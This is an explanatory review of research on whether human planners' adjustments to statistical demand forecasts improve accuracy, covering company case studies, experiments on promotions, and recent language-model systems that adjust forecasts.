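Fildes and Goodwin looked into the reason and found that the forecasters were often trying to work out how much stock the shops should hold. In the article's example, the software forecasts demand of 500 units and the forecaster raises the figure to 550, because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. If customers then buy 500, the company has done what it meant to do, but in the researchers' comparison the system forecast is perfect and the final forecast is 10% too high.

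The retailer's forecasters were making decision overrides but recording them as adjustments to the forecast, so it is unfair to judge them by forecast accuracy. But because the retailer called the adjusted numbers forecasts, other managers could easily mistake them for expected demand and add their own safety margin. Nobody had worked out what chance of running out of stock was acceptable, or checked whether the adjustments led to too much stock.

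The errors were also easy to predict. When the retailer's staff had raised a forecast, past sales and past errors explained about three-quarters of the variation in the next week's error, compared with 16% to 25% for the manufacturers' increases. Errors that recur every week look much more like a standing policy of holding extra stock than a series of bad guesses about demand.

The retailer's forecasters made larger adjustments than the manufacturers' planners did, both up and down. If large adjustments were good in themselves, the retailer's increases should have been among the best in the study.

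### Size or information

The researchers wanted to know whether adjustments help more when the planner has reliable information, but they had no direct way to tell how reliable the information was. Three of the companies' software systems let planners record the reason for an adjustment, but planners did so too rarely and inconsistently to explain their past adjustments from their own notes. The researchers therefore used the size of an adjustment as a stand-in for reliability, assuming that planners make a large change only when they trust the information and hedge with a small one when they do not.

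Fildes and his co-authors assumed that planners make larger adjustments when they have more reliable information. This is reasonable, but the study cannot confirm it because the data did not include the reasons for the adjustments or the quality of those reasons. They found that larger adjustments went in the right direction more often and that size had a clear statistical link with the improvement in accuracy, and they counted this as support for the idea that reliable information helps. Later accounts instead use reliable information to explain why large adjustments do better. *Forecasting in supply chain companies* (2011), a summary of the same study, describes the successful large adjustments as "made for important reasons". *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, is more careful and says that large adjustments "may simply" do better because planners make them for valid reasons.

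Another possible explanation is that the system forecasts were poor. Suppose two products both usually sell about 100 units a month, and a planner with no private information about next month enters 110 for each. The software's forecast was 100 for the first product and 60 for the second, so the planner has adjusted the first forecast by 10% and the second by 83%. If both products sell 100 units, the small adjustment has added an error of 10 units, while the large one has cut the error from 40 units to 10. The large adjustment helped only because the software's forecast was further off, so a better model would remove the advantage.

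The adjustments at the four companies could easily have looked useful because the system forecasts were poor. The working paper describes the companies' statistical methods as far from best practice, and the companies had not tuned them to their own data. In one company the forecasters refused to use sales figures more than three years old, and some forecasts used only the last six months. At the retailer, a naive forecast was more accurate than the system forecast, whether or not anybody adjusted it, and more accurate than the final forecast. When the retailer's forecasters cut a forecast, they reduced the MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%, but the naive forecast had an error of only 24.5%. The researchers suggest that some adjustments may have been a response to bad system forecasts rather than to market information.

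For the manufacturers, the comparison is more favourable to the planners. Where they cut a forecast, their MAPE was 26.6%, compared with 46.9% for the system forecast and 41.4% for the naive forecast. The median errors were 15.7%, 20.7% and 25.2% respectively. The planners evidently had private information that neither the software nor last month's sales could provide, and these cuts are the study's best evidence of it. The evidence is weaker where they raised forecasts. Their MAPE of 39.6% was about the same as the naive forecast's 39.8%, although their median error was clearly lower.

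Adjustments in the same direction as the latest change in sales were the most successful. They reduced the MdAPE by 6.1 percentage points after a rise in sales and by 12.1 points after a fall, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. The researchers think a special event had already begun to affect sales and the planners knew it would continue. But exponential smoothing responds to only a fraction of each change, so a planner who simply thought the software was too slow would have made the same adjustments.

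The working paper also found that the bias in the final forecasts tended to grow with the size of the adjustment, which seems to contradict the usual advice. It concludes that the more important planners think a piece of information is, the more they overweight it. A large adjustment can therefore be in the right direction and still be too large.

Here, however, the researchers measured size as a percentage of actual demand rather than of the system forecast. For example, a planner might twice raise a forecast from 100 to 150, with demand turning out to be 50 the first time and 200 the second. The adjustment is 100% of demand in the first case, where the forecast was far too high, and 25% in the second, where it was too low. This measure makes adjustments look larger in months when demand was disappointing, so some of the growth in bias would appear even if size had nothing to do with it.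 Measuring size against the system forecast puts the software's worst forecasts among the large adjustments, as the example of the two products showed. This has the opposite effect, so each measure favours the conclusion that the researchers drew from it.

Much of the practical advice is based on a chart in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that divides one company's adjustments into four groups by size. Accuracy improved more in the groups with larger adjustments, especially when planners cut the forecast. According to the article, this pattern is typical of the three manufacturers. However, the chart measures improvement with the MdAPE, which ignores rare but very large errors. In this study, the manufacturers' upward adjustments looked good on the median error but bad on the mean. A company that pays for surplus stock after a badly mistaken promotion forecast may care more about the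 mean.

To check the advice against small adjustments, the researchers cancelled the smaller half of the adjustments in forecasts they had set aside for testing. At the manufacturers, the MAPE rose from 42.5% to 45.1% for increases and from 29.8% to 36.0% for cuts, although the MdAPE improved slightly for increases and hardly changed for cuts. Many of the small cuts had been in the right direction but not large enough, so removing them made the forecasts less accurate. The working paper concludes that preventing small adjustments is unlikely to improve accuracy. This is much weaker than the 2009 article's finding that small adjustments often reduced accuracy.

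The two statements can both be true if small adjustments hurt often but not by much. In that case, the better reason to discourage them is that they waste time, as Fildes and Goodwin tell practitioners. At the pharmaceutical company, which spent 80 hours a month in review meetings, that could be reason enough. But it would be a mistake for a planner to respond to the study by raising a hesitant 5% increase to 30%. The planner would have no more information than before, and the larger change could do much more harm.

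## Whether the finding holds in other companies

The broadest evidence comes from the 2025 study by Fildes and colleagues, who collected public data on about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Those studies asked different questions and used different methods, so it was hard to tell whether the companies differed or only the analyses did. The 2025 study analyzed the data from all six with one framework.

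Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the SKUs. That share does not show how much the company gained. Suppose adjustments help 52 SKUs out of 100 and hurt the other 48. If every gain and every loss is 10 units, the average gain is 0.4 units per SKU. If the gains are 20 units and the losses 5, the average gain is 8 units.

The results also varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite an earlier version of the study as finding improvements of 37.5% to 77.5% in bias and 16.5% to 84.4% in accuracy. They don't explain what the percentages measure. They are probably shares of SKUs, because an 84% cut in average error would be extraordinary. If so, planners improved accuracy for about one SKU in six in the worst dataset and five in six in the best. With this much variation, a company can't assume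 that its own planners are near the middle.

The pool may not be an independent test of the four-company findings. Fildes and Goodwin worked on both studies, and the four-company forecasts are an obvious source for the pool. If all 66,000 of them are in it, they make up about 45% of the total, and the retailer whose staff were really setting stock levels alone makes up 38%. Some of the agreement between the two studies would then come from counting the same forecasts twice.

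### Direction, size and what prompts an adjustment

The pooled results match the four-company study on how the direction of an adjustment affects accuracy. Fildes and colleagues found that raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while cutting one typically improved it, particularly when the cut was large. Planners still raised forecasts more often than they cut them. Fahimnia and colleagues found that over 56% of adjustments were upward.

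The retailer's habit of adding safety stock to its forecasts may be more widespread than it seemed, and could explain some of the upward bias usually attributed to optimism. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier laboratory experiments in which forecasters took account of the service level, the company's target for how often it should have enough stock, even though the researchers had told them to forecast the most likely demand and paid them for accuracy. In their own experiment, 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, tended to forecast too high during promotions when the service level was high. These people had no sales target or bonus to protect, so the service level alone was enough to raise their forecasts.

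The evidence on the size of adjustments is less simple. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), an article for practitioners on the same kind of pooled data, reports that smaller adjustments changed performance less. That follows from the arithmetic and fits the four-company researchers' view that small adjustments mainly waste time.

If a large adjustment is a sign of good information, adjustments should also get better as the sale approaches and planners learn more. Van den Broeke and co-authors tested something close to this in 2019 by following adjustments over different time horizons. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, planners in that study made larger and more upward changes closer to the sale, but these changes did not consistently improve accuracy.

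In the pooled study, Fildes and colleagues also found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information that the software lacked. Planners appeared to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting demand. This casts doubt on the idea that large adjustments succeed because planners make them for good reasons. Large cuts might instead work because some system forecasts are plainly too high, for instance just after a promotion, and a planner can see that without any news about the market.

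The researchers also corrected the planners' adjusted forecasts for bias, which improved them. The planners' errors must therefore have followed a pattern consistent enough for a formula to correct.

### Three British healthcare studies

About two decades before the four-company study, Mathews and Diamantopoulos reached much the same conclusions in a series of papers on a British healthcare company, published between 1986 and 1992. According to Feddersen, managers' adjustments improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic, and large adjustments improved the forecast more often than small ones. Feddersen gives no error figures for these papers, so they support the direction of the later findings but not their size. That support is still considerable because it comes from different researchers.

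In *The effects of integrating management judgement into intermittent demand forecasts*, Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2009) studied a harder case from the same sector, products with intermittent demand, which receive no orders in some months. They compared monthly system and final forecasts from the British branch of an international pharmaceutical company with actual sales. Because a forecast of zero can have the lowest average error for such a product, they also measured how each forecast would have affected stock. Fahimnia and colleagues report that in another study of pharmaceutical data, by Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan (2010), adjustments improved accuracy and had a significant effect on stock and service levels.

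This may be the same pharmaceutical company as in the four-company study. The description fits, and Fildes, Goodwin and Nikolopoulos took part in both that study and the 2009 study.

In *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, Fildes and Goodwin (2021) returned to that company, the British subsidiary of an American group, 14 years after they had watched its review meetings and interviewed its managers in the mid-2000s. Their account raises doubt about what the four-company study was comparing.

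A logistics manager had often changed the company's "system forecast" before the product managers adjusted it in the review meeting. The logistics manager chose how much sales history the software should use, usually two years but sometimes as little as six months, and then often moved the trend line on the screen with a mouse until it looked right. Nobody kept the software's original number.

To find out what the first round of changes achieved, Fildes and Goodwin ran the sales history of 136 products through another forecasting program. The median error was 14.5% for the managers' versions, only slightly lower than the 14.8% for the automatic forecasts. Even this may overstate the improvement, because the program had only 24 months of data to learn from.

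In the meetings, managers changed 62% of the forecasts put before them, and the median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%. Yet only 51.3% of the changes made the forecast more accurate. SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, reports that less than 45% of the smallest adjustments did so.

Fildes and Goodwin then split the adjustments by direction and size. They used the average relative error that Davydenko and Fildes had proposed. A positive number means that the adjustments reduced the error:

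| Size of adjustment | Number raised | Forecast value added | Number cut | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 570 | −10.6% | 683 | +3.4% |
| 10% to 50% | 620 | −2.8% | 613 | +25.1% |
| 50% to 100% | 120 | −9.9% | 79 | +69.5% |
| Over 100% | 99 | −8.7% | – | – |
| All sizes | 1,409 | −10.7% | 1,384 | +20.1% |

Cuts did better with each step up in size. Increases made the forecast worse in every size group, and there is no sign that the large ones were safer. At this company, the advice to make fewer but larger adjustments would have worked only for cuts.

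The paper's exact percentages are not reliable. The raised and cut forecasts add up to 2,793, but the paper gives the number of adjusted forecasts as 2,034. For increases of 50% to 100%, its text gives −26.3% and its table −9.9%. The larger loss would fit better, because with −9.9% the overall result for increases is worse than the result for any group within it. The table above also leaves out nine cuts for which the paper reports a value added of 316%, which is impossible because the measure cannot exceed 100%. In these cases, managers seem to have forecast no sales of a product that then sold, so leaving them out makes the cuts look slightly better. These problems are unlikely to reverse the very wide gap between raising and cutting.

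In one of the meetings, the managers were looking for a reason behind every movement in the last three months of sales. Someone suggested that wholesalers build up stock in November, then added: "We always do better in November. Having said that we didn't last year". An explanation like that can give a planner a reason to make a small adjustment to the forecast without giving them any information about next month.

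In 2015 the company replaced the old software with a system that head office had chosen for all regions. The new system stopped managers from altering the statistical settings but still let them adjust the resulting forecasts. A manager who led the change estimated that it had cut the average percentage error by about seven points, though nobody had data to confirm this. The study follows the company for about 15 years, but its accuracy figures cover only 2003 and 2004.

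### Managers in 35 countries

The least favourable results come from Franses and Legerstee, who wrote several papers about a pharmaceutical company headquartered in the Netherlands. Head office sent software forecasts to about 50 local managers in 35 countries, who returned their own forecasts. The managers' forecasts differed from the software's about 90% of the time.

From the start, this comparison showed little benefit from managers' adjustments. Franses and Legerstee (2007), in *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast quality?*, concluded that the forecasts were on average about equally good with or without the managers' contribution. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, found that the managers' forecasts were equally good at best and more often worse. Fildes and Goodwin,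 citing this research, report that 53.5% of adjusted forecasts were worse than the software's.

According to both papers, the managers gave their own opinion too much weight. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, the manager forecasts 150 and the company sells 120. The software misses by 20 and the manager by 30, but a forecast halfway between them, 125, misses by only 5. The manager was right that sales would exceed the software's forecast, and would have been more accurate than the software by raising that forecast half as much.

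The two forecasts can therefore be worth combining even when the manager's is less accurate. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, looked for the mixture that worked best. It gave the most weight to forecasts from managers who had more experience or who departed only modestly from the software. The more often the two forecasts fell on opposite sides of actual sales, as they do in the example, the closer the best mixture was to an equal split.

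Franses and Legerstee (2009) also found, in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, that managers' adjustments were largely predictable, and that a manager's own earlier adjustments had about three times the weight of the software's past errors. Some repetition is reasonable, since a manager who knows that a competitor has left the market should keep raising the forecast until the software catches up. But if managers were responding to the software's mistakes, their adjustments should follow those mistakes more closely than their own past changes. The predictable part of an adjustment is unlikely to contain new information, because a formula could have made it.

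Other evidence appears to directly contradict the four-company study's finding that large adjustments do better. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, averaged the managers' errors and their departures from the software's forecasts for each of 194 combinations of country and product category. Outside the few combinations with enormous errors, a 10% larger average departure went with an error about 8% larger for forecasts one month ahead and about 7% larger for those six months ahead. They note that this conflicts with what Fildes and his co-authors found.

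The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the two studies asked different questions. The four-company researchers measured how much an adjustment improved on the system forecast. Franses and Legerstee measured how large the manager's error was, without subtracting the software's error. Take two invented countries:

| Country | Software misses by | Manager changes the forecast by | Manager misses by |
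|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 10% | 5% | 12% |
| Erratic demand | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The manager with the larger changes has the larger error, as in the study, but that manager halved the software's error while the other one increased it. Franses and Legerstee accounted for several of the managers' habits, such as how often they raised forecasts, but not for how hard the products were to predict. Their two measures also both depend on the manager's forecast, so a manager who enters a wildly high number has, for that reason alone, both a large departure from the software and a large error.

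*What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* appears to analyze the same data but reaches a more moderate conclusion. Smaller adjustments generally gave better forecasts, but very large ones sometimes helped too. A manager with important news may therefore occasionally be right to make a large adjustment, even in a company where too much human input usually did harm.

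In a survey of 42 of these managers, 22 indicated that they did not use the software's forecast as a starting point, so their numbers are separate forecasts and not adjustments in the usual sense. These forecasts also tended to be further from the software's, and more often above it. Some of the harm that seems to come from large adjustments may therefore come from managers who ignored the software.

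### When the software gets better

Human adjustments may also add less where the software is better, because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Each month the Dutch-based company's program refitted a range of models to the latest sales and chose one that had recently performed well. The researchers who studied the four British companies described the companies' statistical methods as far from best practice. Two sets of companies are too few to prove that software quality explains the difference.

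Machine-learning models can learn from thousands of products at once and can use prices, promotions and holidays as inputs. Fildes and Goodwin warn that any value people add to the established process may not carry over to these more complex models.

The variance formula shows why. The planner in the earlier example, who was right in six months out of eight, cut the variance of the error from 400 to 300 with adjustments of 10. Suppose a better model halves the system's errors from 20 units to 10, so the variance is 100 before anyone touches the forecast. The same planner, with the same hit rate and the same adjustments, now leaves it at exactly 100:

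100 + 100 − (2 × 50) = 100

The planner is as skilled as before, but the adjustments are now too large for the errors that remain. Adjustments of 5 would reduce the variance to 75. A company that installs a better model and lets its planners keep adjusting as before could therefore lose the benefit of their adjustments.

The hit rate would probably fall too. If the model already accounts for a promotion, a planner who raises the forecast for it counts the same event twice, which Feddersen lists as double counting bias. In the orange juice example, the model might forecast 1,200 cases because its inputs include the display, and the planner might add another 200 for the same display. Planners can avoid this only if they know which information the model has used, and that is harder to find out with machine learning than with exponential smoothing.

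Once a better model accounts for ordinary promotions and holidays, a larger share of its remaining errors should come from events that no data describe, such as a factory fire at a competitor. A planner who hears about one could still make a large and useful adjustment. There would be fewer occasions for this than with a simpler model, though, and such events could not justify adjusting 60% or 90% of a company's forecasts.

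Software may also take over part of the adjusting. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model revises the baseline forecast. The system limits the kinds of change the model can make and ties each one to evidence. This addresses a long-standing problem, because planners seldom leave a usable record of why they changed a number. If such systems work, the only information planners would have that the software lacks is whatever nobody has written down.

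### What repeats and what depends on the company

| Evidence | Overall effect of adjustments | Raising or cutting | Large or small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four British companies | Better at three of the four | Cutting better | Large better, more clearly for cuts |
| Fildes and colleagues, six pooled studies | Better for just over half of SKUs | Cutting better | Large cuts especially good |
| Fildes and Goodwin, one of the four companies | Slightly better | Cutting better, raising harmful | Large better for cuts only |
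| Mathews and Diamantopoulos, British healthcare | Better | Forecasts became too optimistic | Large better |
| Franses and Legerstee, 35 countries | No better, more often worse | No direct comparison | Small generally better |

The difference between raising and cutting forecasts is the most dependable part of the finding. It appears wherever researchers compared the two directly, and it holds when the error measure changes. The effect of increases varies more between companies. On the same measure, they reduced the error at the household products maker and raised it by about 11% at the pharmaceutical company. Planners at the first company were evidently better able to make use of good news.

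The claim about the size of adjustments holds for cuts but is doubtful for increases. It also depends on how a company already forecasts. Where managers habitually make huge changes or ignore the software, as many did at the Dutch-based company, smaller changes are better.

Whether adjustments help overall depends on the company more than on anything else, and the evidence covers a narrow range of companies. All the single-company studies here come from healthcare, where sales depend on prescriptions, patents and tenders. In the four-company study, promotions were the main reason for adjustments at every company except the pharmaceutical one. The studies give the least coverage to companies where planners should have the most to add because they know about promotions that the software does not account for.

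## Knowledge of coming events that the model lacks

Adjustments should help most when planners know that something is about to change demand and the software has no data on it. This is the usual explanation for why large adjustments help, but the studies of whole companies could rarely test it because planners seldom recorded their reasons.

Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 cases of orange juice and four planners each raise the number to 1,200. The first has a feeling that juice will have a good month. The second noticed that last month's forecast was 150 cases too low. The third knows that a supermarket chain has booked a display, because the booking is in the marketing department's calendar. The fourth has just heard from a buyer that a rival's bottling plant has flooded and will be shut until July. A study that sorts adjustments by size would treat all four the same.

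The first planner has a hunch, with no fact behind it that anyone could check. The second is reacting to an error the smoothing formula has already used. The other two have private information. One knows about a display, which is missing from the software only because nobody has entered the calendar. The other knows about a flood, which no routine input would have covered.

In their 2006 working paper, Fildes and colleagues accept that someone has to change a statistical forecast before a one-off event such as a promotion, but they note that planners adjust forecasts far more often than such events occur.

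Nikolopoulos points out in *Forecasting with quantitative methods the impact of special events in time series* that statistical methods miss both the timing and the impact of special events. A planner with private information about a promotion knows its timing but often has to guess how much it will add to sales.

### Promotions at a household products maker

A company that records which weeks had promotions offers a better test, because researchers can see when an event was under way. In *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012) studied weekly forecasts from such a company, a maker of household products. The data covered 169 products from October 2008 to July 2011. Removing weeks with a zero in the sales or the forecasts left 18,096 cases, of which 1,515 (8%) fell in promotions.

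The company's software used exponential smoothing and took no account of promotions. Its forecasters met colleagues from sales, marketing and production and then adjusted the numbers. They raised the forecast in 82% of the promotion cases. The next table shows the errors, calculated for each product and then averaged over products:

| Measure | Promotion weeks, system forecast | Promotion weeks, final forecast | Other weeks, system forecast | Other weeks, final forecast |
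|---|---|---|---|---|
| MdAPE | 47.1% | 49.9% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| MAPE | 59.1% | 97.4% | 52.8% | 58.1% |
| Median bias | 30.1% too low | 16.2% too high | 2.5% too low | 6.2% too high |

The software's forecasts for promotions were typically 30% too low, so the planners were right to raise them. But they raised them so far that the final forecasts were 16% too high, and the typical error grew slightly. The percentage errors overstate the harm, as explained earlier. When the researchers compared errors in units, using part of the data, adjustments still increased the error in promotion weeks by 14%.

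Trapero and his co-authors then measured the size of each adjustment by dividing it by the standard deviation of that product's sales. This scale does not depend on how good the system forecast was that week, so it avoids a problem in the four-company study, where the software's worst forecasts could end up among the large adjustments. In promotion weeks, increases of up to about three standard deviations reduced the error and larger ones made it worse. Most increases were below that point, but a minority of very large ones, some close to ten standard deviations, did enough harm to make the adjustments look bad overall.

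The planners knew about real promotions, but their largest increases were the ones that failed. This suggests that knowledge of events is not what makes large adjustments work, though the evidence comes from only one company, whose promotions may have been unusually hard to judge.

Cuts outside promotion weeks did better, reducing the average error from 0.70 to 0.66 standard deviations. The researchers think the planners knew a promotion had ended, while the software was still carrying the high sales forward. The planner then knows the size of the change as well as its timing, because sales should return to roughly their earlier level. This may partly explain why cuts beat increases at so many companies, since a planner who raises a forecast for a promotion has no such level to use as a guide.

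### An average uplift and a persuasive story

The nearest thing to a known size is the average effect of past promotions. Suppose the system forecast for the juice, without a promotion, is 1,000 cases, and past promotions have raised sales by 40% on average. The marketing manager explains that this one has double the usual budget and a celebrity, and suggests 80%. Assume for the moment that the story makes no difference, and that the promotion is equally likely to raise sales by 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. The table shows how far each possible forecast would miss:

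| Actual demand | Forecast 1,000 (promotion ignored) | Forecast 1,400 (average uplift) | Forecast 1,600 (halfway) | Forecast 1,800 (the story) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 1,300 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| 1,400 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,600 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Average miss | 400 | 120 | 200 | 400 |

A planner who believes the marketing manager's account of the promotion makes an average error of 400 cases, the same as one who never heard about it. Moving the forecast halfway to the manager's figure reduces the error, but using the average reduces it more.

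Suppose that one in four promotions with a story like this one raises sales by 80%, and the other three raise them by the usual 40%. The forecast with the smallest mean squared error is then the weighted average, an uplift of 50%, or 1,500 cases, so the planner should move the forecast a quarter of the way from 40% to 80%. But a company can know how often such stories come true only if it has kept a record of past stories and their results. The planner also risks counting the celebrity's effect twice, because some of the promotions behind the 40% average may have had celebrities too.

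A recent success can mislead a planner in the same way. If 20 promotions raised sales by an average of 40% and the next one raised them by 80%, including it brings the average only to about 42%.

Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (2019), tested how people use this kind of information. They asked students at three universities in Britain and Turkey to forecast sales of 12 supermarket products during a coming promotion, and told them that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. For each product, the students saw 24 periods of simulated sales, including one past promotion, and an exponential smoothing forecast that left promotions out.

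The screen also showed up to four written reasons why the promotion might do better or worse than average. One was that the company was spending double the usual amount, and another was that focus groups disliked the packs. The reasons had no effect on the simulated sales. The past promotion gave some information about the product, but a single noisy case adds very little when the average is available. The sensible forecast was therefore close to a 50% increase every time.

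The researchers left out participants whose average adjustment was negative, which reduced the sample from 126 to 112. The remaining students forecast a median uplift of 30%, and only a quarter of their forecasts were above 50%. On a baseline of 200 units, a 30% uplift means a forecast of 260 when the average promotion would bring sales to 300. Before the experiment, the same students had guessed that a typical supermarket promotion raised sales by 50%, which was also the figure on the screen, but they did not keep to it in their forecasts.

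The students' forecasts tended to fall between the software's number and the sales in the last promotion. A statistical model of their answers suggests that they would have forecast about 5% more sales if the past promotion had raised sales by 80% instead of 50%. Four negative written reasons lowered the forecast by about 10% compared with four positive ones. Even reasons that cancelled each other out moved people further from the average than no reasons did. Neither a reward for accuracy nor one for high sales made a significant difference.

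A second experiment separated the two distractions by showing thirty executives on an MBA course either a past promotion or written reasons. Those who saw a past promotion followed it more closely than the students had, and the same change from 50% to 80% went with a forecast about 13% higher. Among those who saw reasons, going from two negative reasons to two positive ones raised the forecast by about 14%. When this group had no reasons to read, their mean forecast was a 52% uplift, almost exactly the average they had been told, although the median was 43%.

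The experiments show that people use weak information even when they have a better figure. They can't show that such information is worthless in a real company, because the researchers decided in advance that it would be worthless in the study. Doubling a promotion's budget, for example, may well raise sales. The researchers also admit that participants may have thought it too easy, or even lazy, to enter 50% every time, reasoning that nobody would invite them to a study just to do that. Planners at work may feel something similar.

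*Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* (Goodwin and Fildes, 1999) reports an older experiment in which people used statistical forecasts badly when events disturbed sales. The experiment varied how complicated and noisy the sales history was, how noticeable the information about the event was and how well it predicted sales, and whether and how participants saw a statistical forecast. The forecast improved people's judgement in some conditions. But participants changed it in ordinary periods, when it was already highly reliable, and ignored it in periods with special events, when it would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

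Participants in the 2019 laboratory experiments mostly forecast too little for a promotion, while planners at the household products maker forecast too much. One likely reason is that the experimenters balanced the good news and the bad news. Participants also had no enthusiastic marketing staff or empty shelves to influence them, and they stayed closer to the software's forecast. In both settings, though, people's estimates were worse than the average of past promotions would have been.

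### Once the promotion is in the model

Planners usually know the dates of promotions in advance because their own company sets them. Once someone enters a promotion in the software, it is no longer private information, so much of what planners add could come from a model that can read a promotion calendar.

Trapero and his co-authors built such a model from the household products data. It used ordinary exponential smoothing plus one input, set to 1 in weeks with a promotion and 0 in other weeks. The model estimated from sales in earlier promotion weeks how much a promotion added and how that effect changed from week to week, then added the estimated amount to the forecast. Its inputs did not include the size of the discount, the type of display or the marketing department's hopes.

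The researchers then compared the three forecasts on data they had held back:

| Forecast for promotion weeks | MdAPE | Error relative to the system forecast |
|---|---|---|
| System forecast | 47.7% | 1.00 |
| Final forecast, after adjustment | 50.7% | 1.14 |
| Model with promotion dates | 43.1% | 0.93 |

The model reduced the error by 7% in promotion weeks, while the planners increased it by 14%. The model avoided the planners' worst errors because excitement about a promotion could not affect its forecasts. Promotion dates can also improve forecasts after the promotion, since they can keep a model from treating promotional sales as a lasting rise in demand.

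The simple model has no data to work from when a product has never had a promotion. Trapero, Kourentzes and Fildes (2014), in *On the identification of sales forecasting models in the presence of promotions*, describe a later model that substantially outperformed both experts and statistical benchmarks on weekly data. It pools information across products, so it can also forecast sales for products with a short history.

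The planners' forecasts still contained useful information. When Trapero and colleagues used them alongside the simple model's forecasts in one equation to predict sales, the planners' forecasts had a statistically significant weight. They then built a hybrid of the two, with different weights depending on whether the adjustment was an increase of up to 2.5 standard deviations. They fitted it to 60% of the promotion cases, and on the rest it had the lowest error of all the methods, including a 50–50 average.

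The planners must have known something about individual promotions that a 1 or a 0 could not express, perhaps the size of a discount or which retailer was running it. A company could record those details too. The hybrid therefore shows how much planners added to one very basic model, and they would probably add less to a better one. The hybrid is also based on the assumption that planners would keep adjusting in the same way after learning that a formula would change their numbers, which the researchers doubt.

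Fahimnia and colleagues describe two studies of people working with promotional forecasts. De Baets and Harvey gave people the best possible statistical forecasts, with promotion effects already included, which almost eliminated their biases and reduced their random error by 20%. Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes found that people working with promotional models often misinterpreted the information and adjusted too much, which reduced accuracy. Both results can be true, because people can be more accurate with a good forecast than without one and still make that forecast worse by changing it.

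Besides rare events like the flooded bottling plant, planners also have news that arrives too late for the model. *Judgmental adjustments*, from the OTexts forecasting textbook, lists recent events that are not yet in the data among the things an adjustment can account for. For example, a retailer might phone to say it has cancelled next week's display, which leaves a wrong entry in the calendar. Correcting the calendar and rerunning the model is safer than typing in a new forecast, because the planner doesn't have to estimate anything.

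### When past data mislead the software

Nikolopoulos notes that most special events have no known date, and that economists call them shocks. The 2020 pandemic was an extreme case. Sales of some products collapsed within weeks while others jumped, and nothing in the sales history indicated either change.

Suppose a product has sold 100 units a month for years, and demand then falls to 10 and stays there. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1 on the latest month forecasts 91 after the first month at 10 and still forecasts 58 after the sixth. A planner who entered last month's sales as the forecast would have been right from the second month on.

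Almost anyone could improve a forecast in those conditions. If the system forecasts 100 and demand is 10, every possible cut reduces the error, even a cut to zero. A company that measured its planners' forecast value added during such a month would find excellent results, but those results would be very weak evidence of the planners' skill in a normal year.

Everyone in the company knew about the pandemic, not just the planners, and someone could have adjusted the forecasts for all products at once by resetting the model's starting level or temporarily raising the fraction. Planners could have added more by judging how long the change would last and which products it would affect, but they had no earlier promotions or lockdowns whose effects they could average. The shock also stays in the data. Unless someone marks April 2020 as exceptional, a model may treat that month's collapse in demand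 as normal for April and forecast too little for April 2021.

### Language models that make the adjustment

Planners get some of their information from calendars, emails and news reports, which conventional forecasting models cannot use. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can use this information, and two systems from 2026 use one to adjust another program's forecast.

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes the first system, mentioned earlier, which the travel company Trip.com built. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of data, produces the system forecast. The language model then looks up past sales, holiday dates and notes on earlier adjustments. Before changing the forecast, it must state the event, the affected dates, the direction of the change, the evidence and its confidence. It can multiply, raise,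 lower or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the numbers for particular days.

Software checks every change the language model makes. The model cannot alter past sales or overwrite the original forecast, so the company always has the original and adjusted forecasts and a record of why they differ. Once actual sales come in, the system compares them with both forecasts and stores a note on how well the adjustment worked, which it can look up before a similar event.

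Trip.com tested the system on daily ticket sales for one popular Chinese air route over the 2026 Spring Festival, when sales fell sharply. The system's average error during the holiday was 102 tickets a day (33%), compared with 857 (263%) for TimesFM without adjustments and 507 (156%) for Prophet, a widely used forecasting program that had the holiday dates. TimesFM had forecast that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level, and Prophet had applied much the same holiday effect to every day. The language model made two changes, one for the days before the festival and one for the festival itself, both copied from the pattern of earlier years.

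This improvement is large, but it covers only one route and one holiday. The dates of the Spring Festival are public, and the company's sales data contained the pattern of earlier festivals, so a better conventional model might also have done what the language model did. The comparison also leaves out the analysts who would otherwise have adjusted the forecast, so it can't show whether the system is better than they are.

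Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *JudgeCast*, tested a similar idea more widely, on five sets of electricity prices, one of electricity demand and one of daily sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann. The model Chronos-2 first makes a forecast from past values alone. The language model, GPT-5 mini, then rates each outside factor, such as a promotion or the weather, on a five-step scale from strongly downward to strongly upward, and only then chooses a number to add to or subtract from the forecast. It can refer to earlier cases with similar factors.

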